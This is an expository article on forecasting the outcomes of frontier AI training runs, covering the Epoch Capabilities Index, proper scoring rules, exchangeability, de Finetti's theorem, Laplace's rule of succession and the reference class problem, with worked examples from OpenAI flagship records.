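# Forecasting the results of frontier AI training runs from past runs and expert judgement

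## Training runs, their results and forecasts of them

In a frontier training run, an AI developer produces a model that ranks among the most capable of its day. The developer chooses the design, data and computing power in advance, but finds out how good the model is only by measuring it during and after the run. Governments, investors and developers have to make plans before those measurements exist. Forecasting a run's results means assigning probabilities to them before they are known. Forecasters draw on the record of earlier runs, any data the current run has already produced, and expert judgement.

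### The stages of a run

A run begins with pre-training. The developer starts with a neural network whose parameters, often hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, are initially random. The network is fed text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

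Post-training turns that model into something people can use. The developer typically trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader marks the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned better marks more likely. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, come from this stage. On the launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its flagship model to research and investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends).

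Both stages use compute, which forecasters measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips carry out. The finished model also uses compute each time it answers, and developers offer the same model at several levels of effort, so one run can have several results on the same test. One run can also lead to several products, which forecasters should count as a single run. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable.

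### What a forecaster can try to predict

Training loss is the quantity that a training run is designed to reduce. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a better model has a lower loss. Loss usually falls smoothly during a run, which makes it comparatively easy to predict. But it depends on the data and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so one developer's loss is hard to compare with another's. Frontier developers also seldom publish their losses.

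A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. Scores are public and easy to understand, but each benchmark is informative only for a while, because it cannot distinguish between models when they all score near 0% or near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that scores on a benchmark tend to get close to 100% within one to three years. A model's score also depends heavily on the benchmark. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort scored 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems.

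A time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds with a stated reliability, often 50%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

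### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines benchmarks to keep comparing models after they approach the maximum score on individual ones. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number, which Epoch compares to a chess player's rating, and it likens a benchmark's difficulty to the rating of a chess puzzle. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the underlying method on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings. The missing scores are tolerable as long as the benchmarks have models in common. For example, if models A and B both took one benchmark, and B and C both took another, A and C can be compared through B even though they never took the same test.

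The curve that turns capability into a score comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets educational testers compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope governs how fast the score climbs around that point. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4:

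| Expected result | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a model with ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Score of a model with ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Score of a model with ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Gain in ECI that lifts a score from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above WeirdML's difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by 0.08 gives about 0.37, which the formula converts to a score of 59%. A forecaster can use the same calculation to convert a predicted ECI into predicted scores on particular benchmarks.

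The formula does not fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to those two. An ECI of 160 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. According to Epoch AI's notes on reading the scores, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Ho and colleagues had tested that link by fitting a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.75 for a line based on scores from one science benchmark, GPQA Diamond.

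Their paper estimated all the numbers by least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a best estimate and a range of plausible values. The ranges are wide for frontier models, where forecasters most want precision. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, which set the frontier record in June 2026, at 162.48, with a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76. That interval is about as wide as the record's rise over the preceding four months. A forecast of an ECI score has to allow for this measurement error as well as uncertainty about the model.

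The fit uses no release dates, developers' names or compute figures, so a steady rise in ECI over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. Its weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Developers can also inflate a model's index by tuning the model to popular benchmarks. And because Epoch refits everything together when new results arrive, a model's ECI can change even if nobody has tested it again.

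### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast of a result is a probability distribution over its possible values, tied to a resolution rule that fixes in advance what will count as the actual value. For example, people trade on the answers to questions on the site Manifold, and one question there is *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* In a March 2026 copy, the market gave 1.8% to a score below 155, 4% to 155–160, 11% to 160–165, 21% to 165–170, 29% to 170–175, 19% to 175–180, and 7% each to 180–185 and to anything higher. This implies a 62% chance of 170 or more and a median near 172. The question resolves to the highest score that Epoch reports as of 31 December 2026, on whatever version of the index is then official. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person resolving the question may adjust them or declare the outcome ambiguous. This clause is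 necessary because Epoch keeps refitting the index, but it leaves traders with some risk unrelated to AI.

A forecasting question about a benchmark score needs strict rules for which result counts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (Business Standard) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The model scored 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard set-up, which did not. A question about "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" would have had two correct answers. Smaller differences in testing can also decide a close question. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that when OpenAI compared the later GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, Astra's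 score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113.

One way to judge a forecaster once results are in is to check their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which they gave a 70% chance happened. Checking this takes a series of runs, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome of a single run. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the answers turn out to be yes, but their forecasts give no information about which events are more likely.

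The Brier score measures how close the probabilities came to the outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The 62% forecast for an ECI of 170 or more would score (0.62 − 1)² = 0.14 if the record reaches 170 and (0.62 − 0)² = 0.38 if it does not.

Suppose a trader believes the 62% figure but considers reporting a higher one. By their own estimate, reporting 62% gives an expected Brier score of 0.62 × 0.14 + 0.38 × 0.38, or about 0.24. Reporting 90% gives 0.62 × 0.01 + 0.38 × 0.81, or about 0.31, which is worse. Any other number would also give a worse expected score than 62%. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Scoring by distance from the outcome without squaring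 it is not proper, because the trader would then do best by reporting 100%. Other proper rules, such as the log score, differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes.

### Who knows what before a run ends

A training run's developer knows the most about it. Before the large run starts, its researchers can train much smaller models with the same recipe and record how the loss changes with size. During the run, they watch the loss and can test checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model saved at intervals, though these tests can't establish how much the remaining training will add. They also know the compute, the data and the plan for post-training, and they may have better measurement tools than outsiders. According to a third-party digest under the heading *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its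 internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Outsiders work from what developers have released. Epoch AI's public tables list each model's developer, release date and score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with its interval. In a reply under the post that launched the index, Epoch AI said that compute data are much more limited for closed models, whose parameters the developer does not release, and especially for recent ones. When Epoch estimates a run's compute or size from outside, it attaches a confidence label, which its *Changelog* ties to 90% intervals.

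Developers choose which results to announce, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It cannot do this for models that are never released. Because abandoned runs are missing from the data, past releases probably make the typical training run look more successful than it is.

Outside evaluators learn about a model before the public does, though generally after most of the training is over. According to the Hindustan Times report, evaluators including METR and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Fable 5.2 before its release.

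Because insiders and outsiders have different evidence, an insider who gives some result a 90% chance and an outsider who gives it 40% can both be well calibrated. Most people who want a forecast don't have the developer's data, so a method that needs it is of little use to them.

### Two routes from past runs to a forecast

An outsider with a table of past results can treat the runs as interchangeable, or "exchangeable" in statistical terms. This means treating the next run as another case of the same kind and assuming that the order of the earlier runs carries no information. Forecasting is then mostly counting. Epoch's list of successive records among reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, contains twelve improvements, seven of which were at least two ECI points. Someone who judged record-setting models interchangeable would start with a probability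 of about seven in twelve that the next record will beat the last by two points or more. The count ignores whether the model came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and whether big gains came early or late. The difficulty with this method is judging whether it is reasonable to ignore such differences.

Forecasters can instead assume that progress has an underlying rate and extrapolate it. On this assumption, a model due in a year should score higher than one due next month. Epoch measures the rate since September 2024 at 14 ECI points a year. The forecaster adds the expected gain to the current record and widens the distribution to allow for error in the rate and scatter around the trend. The assumption can fail even when the trend line has fitted past results well. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive because it leaves out the causes of the trend and so would not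 show if those causes weakened.

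## Treating past runs as interchangeable

The results of past runs are interchangeable, or "exchangeable", if the forecaster gives every ordering of them the same probability. For example, if 1 marks a run that meets some criterion, such as setting a new frontier record, and 0 marks a run that does not, then the sequences 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1 must be equally probable. The forecaster can still think two successes more likely than one.

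Fortini and Petrone (2024) emphasise in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that exchangeability expresses a person's information and is not a physical property of the sequence. No two frontier runs use the same design, data and compute, but someone can still judge their results exchangeable if they know of no difference that makes success more likely in one run than in another. They should drop that judgement if they learn of such a difference.

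### Exchangeable results are not independent

If a forecaster treats results as independent, with a known probability of success, earlier results cannot change the forecast of the next one. Treating them as exchangeable lets the forecaster learn about an unknown probability of success from earlier results. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a developer's runs set records either 90% of the time or 50% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The chance of a record in the first run is then 70%. If that run sets a record, the 90% hypothesis becomes more credible, and the chance for the second run rises to 76%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 57%.

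The order still makes no difference. A success followed by a failure has probability ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17, and so does a failure followed by a success. If the results were independent, each with a 70% chance of success, the probability of either order would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. As Fortini and Petrone explain, the results depend on each other only in the forecaster's probabilities. One run need not influence the next, but each provides information about the others.

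### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that all exchangeable yes-or-no results have the structure of this example, provided that the sequence could continue for ever. For any particular sequence of n results with s successes,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\mu(\theta)$$

θ is a hidden parameter, the success rate, and μ is a probability distribution over its possible values. The forecaster can therefore calculate as though each run succeeded independently with probability θ, while being unsure what θ is. In the example, μ assigns probability one half to each of 0.9 and 0.5. The theorem derives θ from the forecaster's judgement about order, so the mathematics alone does not determine whether θ is a real chance or a summary of beliefs.

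The theorem is easiest to understand from a finite result that Zabell (1989) sets out in *The Rule of Succession*. Take N exchangeable results, and suppose the forecaster learns only that K of them are successes. Exchangeability makes every ordering of K successes and N − K failures equally probable, and learning K doesn't change that. The probabilities are the same as for drawing all the balls at random, without replacement, from an urn of K white and N − K black balls. Before learning K, the forecaster has a probability for each value from 0 to N. Any N exchangeable results therefore behave as if someone had picked one of N + 1 urns using those probabilities and then drawn all its balls in this way.

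If N grows while the forecaster still looks only at the first n draws, removing those balls hardly changes the proportion of white balls left in the urn. With 7 white balls in 10, the chance of drawing two white balls in a row is 7/10 × 6/9, or 0.467. With 700 in 1,000, it is 0.4898. Putting the first ball back would make it 0.49 in either case. In the limit, every draw is white with the same probability θ = K/N whatever came before, which gives the term θ^s(1 − θ)^(n−s). The forecaster's probabilities for K become the distribution μ.

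### From a count to a probability

To get a forecast out of the theorem, the forecaster has to choose μ. The usual choice is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) for two positive numbers a and b. The probability that the next run succeeds is the probability of the past results with one more success, divided by the probability of the past results alone:

$$P(\text{next run succeeds})=\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{a+s}(1-\theta)^{b+n-s-1}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{a+s-1}(1-\theta)^{b+n-s-1}\,d\theta}=\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}$$

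This is the beta-binomial forecast. The numbers a and b work like counts of successes and failures from imaginary earlier runs, and real results gradually outweigh them. Setting both to 1 makes every value of θ equally likely at the start and gives a forecast of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Setting both to 0.5 gives Jeffreys' prior, which puts more weight on values of θ near 0 and 1 and makes the forecast (s + 0.5)/(n + 1).

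Zabell shows that, besides exchangeability, Laplace's rule needs the assumption that every total number of successes is equally probable in advance. The philosopher C. D. Broad found in 1918, as others had before him, that the rule then holds exactly for a finite number of runs. A forecaster therefore needn't assume that a developer will train models forever.

The assumption is less neutral than it looks, because it makes an unbroken run of successes improbable from the start. If the first n results are all successes, the chance that all N results will be is only (n + 1)/(N + 1). After six records in six attempts, Laplace's rule gives an 88% chance that the seventh will be a record, but only a 54% chance that the next six all will be. Someone who believes that a developer never fails should put some prior weight on θ = 1 exactly, a remedy that Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed in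 1919.

### Will the next flagship set a record?

Suppose a forecaster in June 2026 wants the probability that OpenAI's next flagship will get a higher ECI score than every earlier model. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, which runs to that month, has six OpenAI flagship releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, if GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, counts as one.

| Flagship | Release | ECI | Best earlier score | Gain |
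|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 147.10 | +2.90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.84 | 150.48 | −0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.75 | 153.43 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | 154.72 | +1.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.22 | 155.85 | +0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.63 | 157.91 | +0.72 |

Five of the six runs set a record. Laplace's rule gives the next one a probability of 6/8, or 75%, and Jeffreys' prior gives 5.5/7, or 79%. So the choice between these two standard priors matters little here, even with only six cases.

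Six cases leave the underlying rate very uncertain. A forecaster who starts from the uniform prior should be 90% confident that θ is between about 0.48 and 0.95. This uncertainty changes the forecast for several runs together, though not for a single run. The chance that the next three flagships all set records is 6/8 × 7/9 × 8/10, or 47%, because each success would raise the probability of the next. Cubing the 75% chance for one run gives 42%, which is too low.

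The count is also uncertain. GPT-5.2 beat the earlier record by only 0.32 points, and its 90% interval runs from 151.23 to 160.30. If Epoch refitted the index and GPT-5.2 fell just short of the record, the count would drop to four in six, and the forecasts to 62.5% with the uniform prior and 64.3% with Jeffreys'. Such reversals happen. Epoch has published a score of 162.48 for Claude Fable 5 and a list of records that includes it, but in the June table Fable 5 is at 161.00, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29.

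The forecaster also has to decide where to start counting. Going back to February 2025 adds GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, which did not set records, and o3, which did. That makes six records in nine runs, for which Laplace's rule gives 64%. The theorem doesn't determine the right starting point. That depends on whether the forecaster thinks the earlier runs resemble the next one, given that GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, unlike all the later models, were not reasoning models.

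### What counts as one trial

Each flagship in that calculation was one trial. OpenAI also sold more powerful Pro versions of four of them and released smaller mini and nano versions of two. A forecaster could count all of these or could count calendar years, and the same history then gives different numbers:

| One trial | Trials with a record | Laplace's forecast for the next trial |
|---|---|---|
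| A flagship, from GPT-5 | 5 of 6 | 75% |
| Any of these models or versions, weakest first on days with several | 9 of 14 | 62.5% |
| A calendar year, 2023 to 2026 | 4 of 4 | 83% |

Some of the variation is harmless because the forecasts answer different questions. A nano version was never likely to set a record, so nobody should judge it exchangeable with a flagship. But the forecasts also conflict when they answer the same question, such as how likely OpenAI is to set at least one record in a year with five flagship releases. The yearly count gives 83%. The flagship count gives over 99%, since the probability of five misses in a row is 2/8 × 3/9 × 4/10 × 5/11 × 6/12, or 0.8%.

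Counting a standard model and a Pro version from the same training run as two trials also exaggerates the evidence, because the second result is close to a repeat of the first. Even the six flagships may represent fewer than six independent efforts, because Epoch's table does not record which releases share a pre-trained model. A forecaster who suspects that some do should give the count less weight.

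The conflict over years and flagships comes partly from the prior. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however trials are defined. Before any data, it therefore gives a 50% chance of a record in a single year if each year is a trial, but an 83% chance of at least one record in five flagships if each flagship is a trial. Tom Davidson met the same difficulty in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy on when developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. He treats the years since the founding of AI research in 1956 as a series of failed attempts. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that m trials all fail is 1/(m + 1), so a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI within ten years a 91% chance when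 counting in years, 83% when counting in two-year periods, and 99% when counting in months.

Davidson's remedy is to choose the prior from knowledge about comparable projects, which makes it "semi-informative". One input is the first-trial probability, written 1/M, which replaces Laplace's 50%. The other is the number of virtual successes, v, which controls how fast failures lower the forecast. After n failures, the probability of success on the next trial is

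$$\frac{1}{M+n/v}$$

This is the beta-binomial forecast again, with a = v and b = v(M − 1). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example that starts from a 1-in-100 chance. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. A forecaster who was surer of the difficulty beforehand uses more virtual successes and so learns less from failure.

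A forecaster can keep the answer from depending on whether a trial lasts a month or a year by first fixing the chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% over twenty years, and deriving the first trial's probability from it. Shorter trials then have lower starting probabilities, which cancels the effect of there being more of them. In the OpenAI example, the forecaster would remove the conflict between priors by choosing a prior probability for a record within a year and deriving the prior for each flagship from it.

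The choice of trial still affects the forecast after this correction. Besides calendar years, Davidson tries counting each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, or each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with compute. The last two are higher because he expected research effort and compute to grow fast, which means more trials per year. Choosing a trial therefore involves assuming whether time, research or compute drives success.

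In a comment under *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues that nobody has to believe in literal trials, because the framework ends in a probability distribution over the effort required, which a forecaster can judge directly. The objection has less force for frontier models, because developers release them on known dates and evaluators score each one. Davidson also concedes that his framework leaves out evidence about how close AI already is to the goal, and this weakness does carry over to frontier models. In a count of records, a flagship that beats the old record by three points counts the same as one that beats it by a third of a point.

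### Results that exclude one another

De Finetti's formula can fail when the number of results is limited. Suppose exactly one of five developers will have the top ECI score on 31 December, and a forecaster has no reason to favour any of them. If we write 1 for the leader and 0 for the others, the five results are exchangeable. Each developer has a 20% chance of leading, but the probability that any two both lead is zero.

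No mixture of independent trials can reproduce this. In a mixture, the probability that two given results are both successes is the average of θ², which is at least the square of the average of θ. With an average of 0.2, that probability would be at least 0.04, so one developer's success would leave the others' chances unchanged or raise them. Here it reduces them to zero, and the correlation between any two of the five results is −1/4.

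The urn version has no trouble with this case, since it corresponds to one urn with one white ball and four black ones. De Finetti also gave a general rule of succession for finite sequences, which Zabell reproduces. After s successes and f failures, it can be written as

$$P(\text{next succeeds})=\frac{s+1}{s+1+(f+1)R}$$

where R is the prior probability of ending with s successes in s + f + 1 trials, divided by the prior probability of ending with s + 1. When R is 1, this is Laplace's rule. When a second success is impossible, R is infinite after the first one and the forecast drops to zero. Past successes can therefore make the next success less likely without any breach of exchangeability.

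To forecast which developer will lead, it is often better to treat each date as one trial with five possible outcomes, one for each developer. The probabilities then add up to 100%, which separate yes-or-no forecasts for the five developers would not guarantee. The philosopher W. E. Johnson extended Laplace's rule to this case in 1924. After M trials with t possible outcomes, an outcome that has occurred m times has a probability of (m + 1)/(M + t). In Epoch's table, an OpenAI model had the highest score at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. With five contenders, the rule gives OpenAI a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 5), or 50%, for the next year-end and each rival 12.5%. Three dates are very little evidence, though, and the result depends on the number of contenders. With four, OpenAI's probability would be 57%.

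De Finetti's formula is approximately correct for a finite sequence that is a small part of a longer exchangeable one. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the error in 1980. If n yes-or-no results are the first of N exchangeable ones, some mixture of independent trials gives every event about those n results a probability within 2n/N of the correct one. Their bound comes from comparing draws from an urn with and without replacement. The two can differ only if a ball that was put back is drawn again, which seldom happens when the urn holds far more balls than the forecaster draws.

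The OpenAI forecast involves seven results, those of six past flagships and the next one. If the forecaster would judge 1,000 flagships exchangeable, the error is at most 1.4 percentage points. If they would judge only 20 exchangeable, the bound is 70 points, which is too loose to be much use. The actual error may be far smaller, and Broad's result implies that it is exactly zero under the assumption behind Laplace's rule.

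### Which measurements can be exchangeable

The results discussed so far have been successes and failures, but forecasters often want to predict a score. Raw scores from successive flagship models are not exchangeable. The six OpenAI scores would be in ascending order if GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 swapped places. If the scores were exchangeable, all 720 possible orders of six different numbers would be equally probable. Only six of those orders are ascending or one swap of neighbours away from ascending, so the chance of a sequence at least this orderly would be 1 in 120.

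Treating raw scores as exchangeable leads to an equally implausible forecast. Each of seven scores would be equally likely to be the highest, so the seventh flagship would have only a 1-in-7 chance of beating the previous six. Someone who believes that newer models tend to be better cannot accept this. Exchangeable scores are also incompatible with the earlier judgement about records, because the nth score would have a 1/n chance of being the best so far, making records steadily rarer.

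Subtracting the record that stood when each model came out removes most of the upward trend. The resulting gains range from −0.64 to +2.90, in no obvious order. The six gains in the table divide the number line into seven intervals, and if the next gain is exchangeable with them, it is equally likely to fall into any of the seven. Five intervals are entirely above zero, one is entirely below it, and one contains it, so the chance of a new record is between 5/7 and 6/7, or 71% to 86%. This agrees with the 75% from Laplace's rule and needs no beta prior. The same method gives a 1-in-7 chance that the next model will beat the record by more than 2.90 points.

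Gains still depend on timing. GPT-5 made the largest gain after almost four months without a new record, while GPT-5.4 gained 0.37 points four weeks after the previous record. A forecaster who knows that a release will follow a long gap since the last record should therefore expect a larger gain than usual.

Comparing runs by their deviations from a trend corrects for release date. One such trend is a line that passes through GPT-5's score and rises 14 ECI points a year, the rate Epoch measures for the frontier record. The six flagships deviate from it by 0, −3.9, −1.1, −1.1, −1.8 and −1.3 points. If the next deviation is exchangeable with these, it has a 5-in-7 (71%) chance of falling between the lowest and the highest. For a release on 7 August 2026, when the line reaches 164, that range is a score of about 160.1 to 164. Raising or lowering the whole line would shift all the deviations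 equally and leave this forecast the same.

A different slope would change the forecast, so this version of the method depends on an assumed rate of progress. If the rate changes, later models will drift to one side of the trend line, and their deviations from it will no longer be exchangeable. The deviations may also not be exchangeable if one strong model tends to follow another.

The lengths of past leads may not be interchangeable either. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year from March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. If the lengths of these leads were exchangeable, the longest would be equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, with about a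 1 in 18 chance of coming first. That is weaker evidence against exchangeability than the 1 in 120 for raw scores, especially for someone who noticed the pattern before calculating its probability. But competition at the frontier has grown since 2023, which is a separate reason to expect shorter leads. A forecaster estimating how long the next leader will last should probably exclude GPT-4's lead.

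## Allowing for differences between developers

A forecast based on past runs can depend heavily on which runs are counted. When only OpenAI's own flagships were counted, Laplace's rule gave the next one a 75% chance of setting a frontier record. But a forecaster could instead count all runs of that model's size, or all runs from its year. If, to use invented figures, 10 of 30 runs of that size and 12 of 60 runs from that year set records, the same rule would give 34% and 21%, respectively.

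### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrower classes contain runs that are more like the next one, but fewer of them. There may be only one earlier OpenAI run of the same size in the same year. If it set a record, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance that the next run will too, but this figure depends more on the prior than on the single result. Reichenbach's advice also doesn't settle whether to use the developer's runs or the runs of a given size, because neither class contains the other.

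Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem, which many people treat as a fault of frequentism, also arises in other forms for rival views of probability. Frequentism defines a probability as a proportion within a class of cases. On the classical view, a probability is a share of the equally possible cases, which depends on how someone divides up those cases. On the logical view, it is the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, which depends on the evidence chosen and the language used to describe it. On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce a result, but a training run belongs to many kinds of set-up at once.

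Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid choosing a reference class if they accept any coherent set of degrees of belief. Hájek objects that this view doesn't explain why probabilities should guide decisions, since it permits a forecast of 5% as readily as one of 95%. Subjectivists who add a rule that degrees of belief should follow observed frequencies must again choose which frequencies to use.

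Hájek proposes to treat conditional probability as basic. Instead of a single probability of setting a record, the next flagship model then has one given its developer and another given its size, and these don't contradict each other. He concedes that the forecaster still has to decide which one to act on. Conditioning on everything known about the run doesn't settle this by itself, because no past run matches it in every respect.

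Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) that statistics alone can't solve the problem for an individual case, but that it is milder for someone who makes many predictions at once. A bank that scores a million loans can look at the loans on which two reference classes disagree and see which class gave better predictions. A forecaster of frontier runs has far fewer results to learn from and so depends more on judgement about how alike the developers are.

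### Partially exchangeable runs

Bruno de Finetti's concept of partial exchangeability offers a way to use a developer's own runs together with everyone else's. Events of several types are partially exchangeable if order makes no difference within each type, though it may across types. Fortini and Petrone recount his example of two coins. Someone who thinks the coins are identical can treat all the tosses as exchangeable. If the coins are completely different, tosses of one carry no information about the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one should still affect the forecast for the other, but less directly.

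With training runs, the types are developers. Swapping two OpenAI results leaves the joint probability unchanged, but swapping an OpenAI result with an Anthropic one may not. De Finetti's theorem extends to this case, with a hidden success rate for each of M developers:

$$P(\text{results})=\int \prod_{j=1}^{M}\theta_j^{s_j}(1-\theta_j)^{n_j-s_j}\,d\mu(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M)$$

Developer j has had s_j successes in n_j runs, and μ is now a joint distribution over all the developers' success rates. μ determines what we can learn about one developer from another's results. All runs are exchangeable if μ makes the rates equal, while each developer needs a separate forecast if μ makes them independent.

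For an intermediate case, suppose that developers A and B are both like the one in the earlier example, with a success rate of either 90% or 50%, and that there is an 80% chance their rates are the same. If A's first run sets a record, the chance that its next run will set one too rises from 70% to 76%, as before, and the chance for B's next run rises from 70% to 73%. B's chance would have stayed at 70% if the two rates were independent, and would have risen to 76% if they were known to be equal.

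Fortini and Petrone show that using every developer's results gives an expected squared error no larger than using one developer's results alone, where the expectation is calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities. Other developers' results help most when a developer has a short record. As its own results accumulate, they outweigh the others, and in the limit the other developers' results add nothing.

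Some developers may be more alike than others. Fortini and Petrone give the example of hospitals that treat patients with different doses of a drug. A forecaster should expect hospitals that use similar doses to have similar success rates. Similarly, a forecaster could expect developers with similar compute budgets to have similar rates.

### Reasoning by analogy

De Finetti regarded partial exchangeability as a kind of reasoning by analogy. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, uses it to fill a gap in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's system, which bases the probability of an outcome on how often that outcome has occurred and makes little use of evidence from cases that are merely similar.

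Huttegger accepts that an analogy should lose its influence over time if the cases are like two separate coins. He thinks it might not if the cases share a lasting cause, as different metals presumably do when they conduct electricity. For such cases he derives a rule in which the analogy has a permanent weight. For developers A and B, the probability that A's next result is of kind i is

$$P(\text{A's next result is of kind } i)=\frac{n_{iA}+\beta\, n_{iB}+\alpha_i}{N_A+\beta N_B+\sum_k\alpha_k}$$

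Here n_iA and n_iB are the numbers of results of kind i for each developer, and N_A and N_B are their totals across all kinds. The α terms work like imaginary earlier results, as in Laplace's rule. In forecasts for A, the weight β sets how much one of B's results counts compared with one of A's. Forecasts for B use a separate weight, so a leader's results can count for more in forecasts about an imitator than the imitator's do in forecasts about the leader. *Analogical Predictive Probabilities* (Huttegger, 2019) extends the rule to more than two groups.

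Huttegger's derivation needs at least three kinds of result, such as no record, a record by less than two points, and a record by two points or more. Suppose A has beaten the record by two points or more in both of its releases, B has in two of its ten, and each α is 1. The chance that A does it again is 60% if β is 0, 49% if β is 0.2, and 33% if β is 1.

A permanent weight can keep a forecast biased however much evidence accumulates. Suppose that A and B release models equally often for many years, and that such large gains make up 50% of A's releases and 20% of B's. With β at 0.2, the forecast for A settles at 45% instead of 50%. Huttegger defends permanent weights for groups with a persistent dependence between them. This defence seems weak for AI developers, because a long record of A's own results would already reflect most of what A has in common with B.

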